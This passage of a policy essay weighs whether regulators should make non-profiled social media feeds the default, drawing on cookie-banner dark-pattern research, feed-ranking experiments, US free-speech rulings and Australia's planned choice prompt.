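Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, argues that Article 17 makes people protect themselves against features that companies design and test to hold their attention. Even a lawful off switch can demand more persistence than most users have. The low uptake of most optional tools supports the argument, as does Meta's conduct in the Netherlands, where the company made its apps remember people's choice of feed only after a court order.

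EDRi's adviser also expects a repeat of cookie banners, with companies making the controls tiresome, people blaming the EU, and politicians then weakening the rules. There is good evidence for the first step. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found that removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

But cookie banners also show that opt-in rules can lead to repeated requests for consent. EU law already makes "no tracking" the default for most cookies, and websites show banners to persuade people to leave that default. If the non-profiled feed became the default, platforms would have the same reason to keep asking for permission to personalise it. The problem might be smaller, since people use a few social apps but visit hundreds of websites, and the proposed ban on repeated requests would help.

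Campaigners have some public support. Among people who backed EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. However, people choose whether to answer a consultation, and this figure leaves out anyone who opposed action. The question was about features like autoplay, and someone who dislikes autoplay may be happy with personalised recommendations.

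Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to the think tank EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Existing law does partly deal with manipulative design, as the Dutch case showed, but the DSA still lets platforms make a profiled feed the default for everyone.

### Would people lose something they value?

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian journalists that satisfaction falls sharply when people switch to a chronological feed. The Next Web replies that he was mainly describing less engagement and less time on the app, which is what Australian legislators want. That reply holds for time spent, but if people enjoy the app less, they are worse off too, not only Meta. Mosseri didn't provide the survey results, so it is hard to say how large the drop in satisfaction is or whether it lasts.

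The independent evidence is mixed. In the 2020 experiment, some people with chronological feeds moved to TikTok and YouTube, which suggests that their feeds lacked something they wanted. But users in the 2023 Twitter audit only slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts, and the X experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing.

These studies covered platforms where people follow friends, public figures and news outlets. Personalisation probably matters much more on TikTok, because people rely on it to find videos by strangers. A non-profiled default there might show everyone the same popular videos. A chronological feed would be empty for a new user who follows nobody.

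Platforms can also cite the Facebook experiment to argue that a chronological default spreads low-quality content. But that experiment may have overstated the rise in untrustworthy content, and uncivil posts became rarer. The objection is a reason to avoid pure time order on some platforms, but it doesn't justify profiling, because a platform can demote an unreliable website for everyone without predicting anything about the reader.

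The evidence for a non-profiled default is also incomplete, because neither large experiment found that leaving a ranked feed changed people's political attitudes. In the X experiment, only starting to use the ranked feed had an effect. If that result applies more widely, a new default would help new users most and long-time users of the ranked feed comparatively little. However, participants who began with the chronological feed had chosen it, so new users may react differently.

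### Does a default restrict speech?

American companies argue that selecting and ordering posts is expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own standards about content. It left open whether this protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. The argument is weakest for feeds ranked purely by engagement, where the platform predicts what users will click and expresses little view of its own.

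A law that only sets a default restricts less speech than a ban because users can switch, but an American court may still block it. The ruling on California's 2024 law blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default, even though a parent could have changed the setting.

The EU's General Court has already weighed free expression against Amazon's duty to offer a non-profiled option, and it upheld the duty on consumer protection grounds. But that duty affected only customers who had asked for the option. A mandatory default would also determine what a company can show people who have expressed no preference, so the Commission would need stronger evidence of a benefit to justify it.

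### Asking people once

In September 2026, the Australian government said platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, according to Associated Press' *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, contrasts this plan with the DSA, which requires an option that people must find for themselves.

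The bill is still before parliament. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation* that the government agreed amendments with the Australian Greens in November in return for their support. US authorities oppose the plan and have raised concerns about censorship and about control over American companies.

For adults, there is a stronger case for a prompt of this kind than for mandating either default. People differ in which feed they prefer, non-profiled feeds haven't been shown to benefit their users, and a direct question reaches people who would never search the settings. But the choice would be forced only if users couldn't dismiss the notification. Otherwise, everyone who swiped it away would keep the old default.

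The wording of the choice would also matter, since "Keep your personalised experience" and "Let us track what you watch" could describe the same button. New users can't know which feed they will prefer until they have tried both, so a platform could let them use each for a week and then ask. It should then remember their answer.
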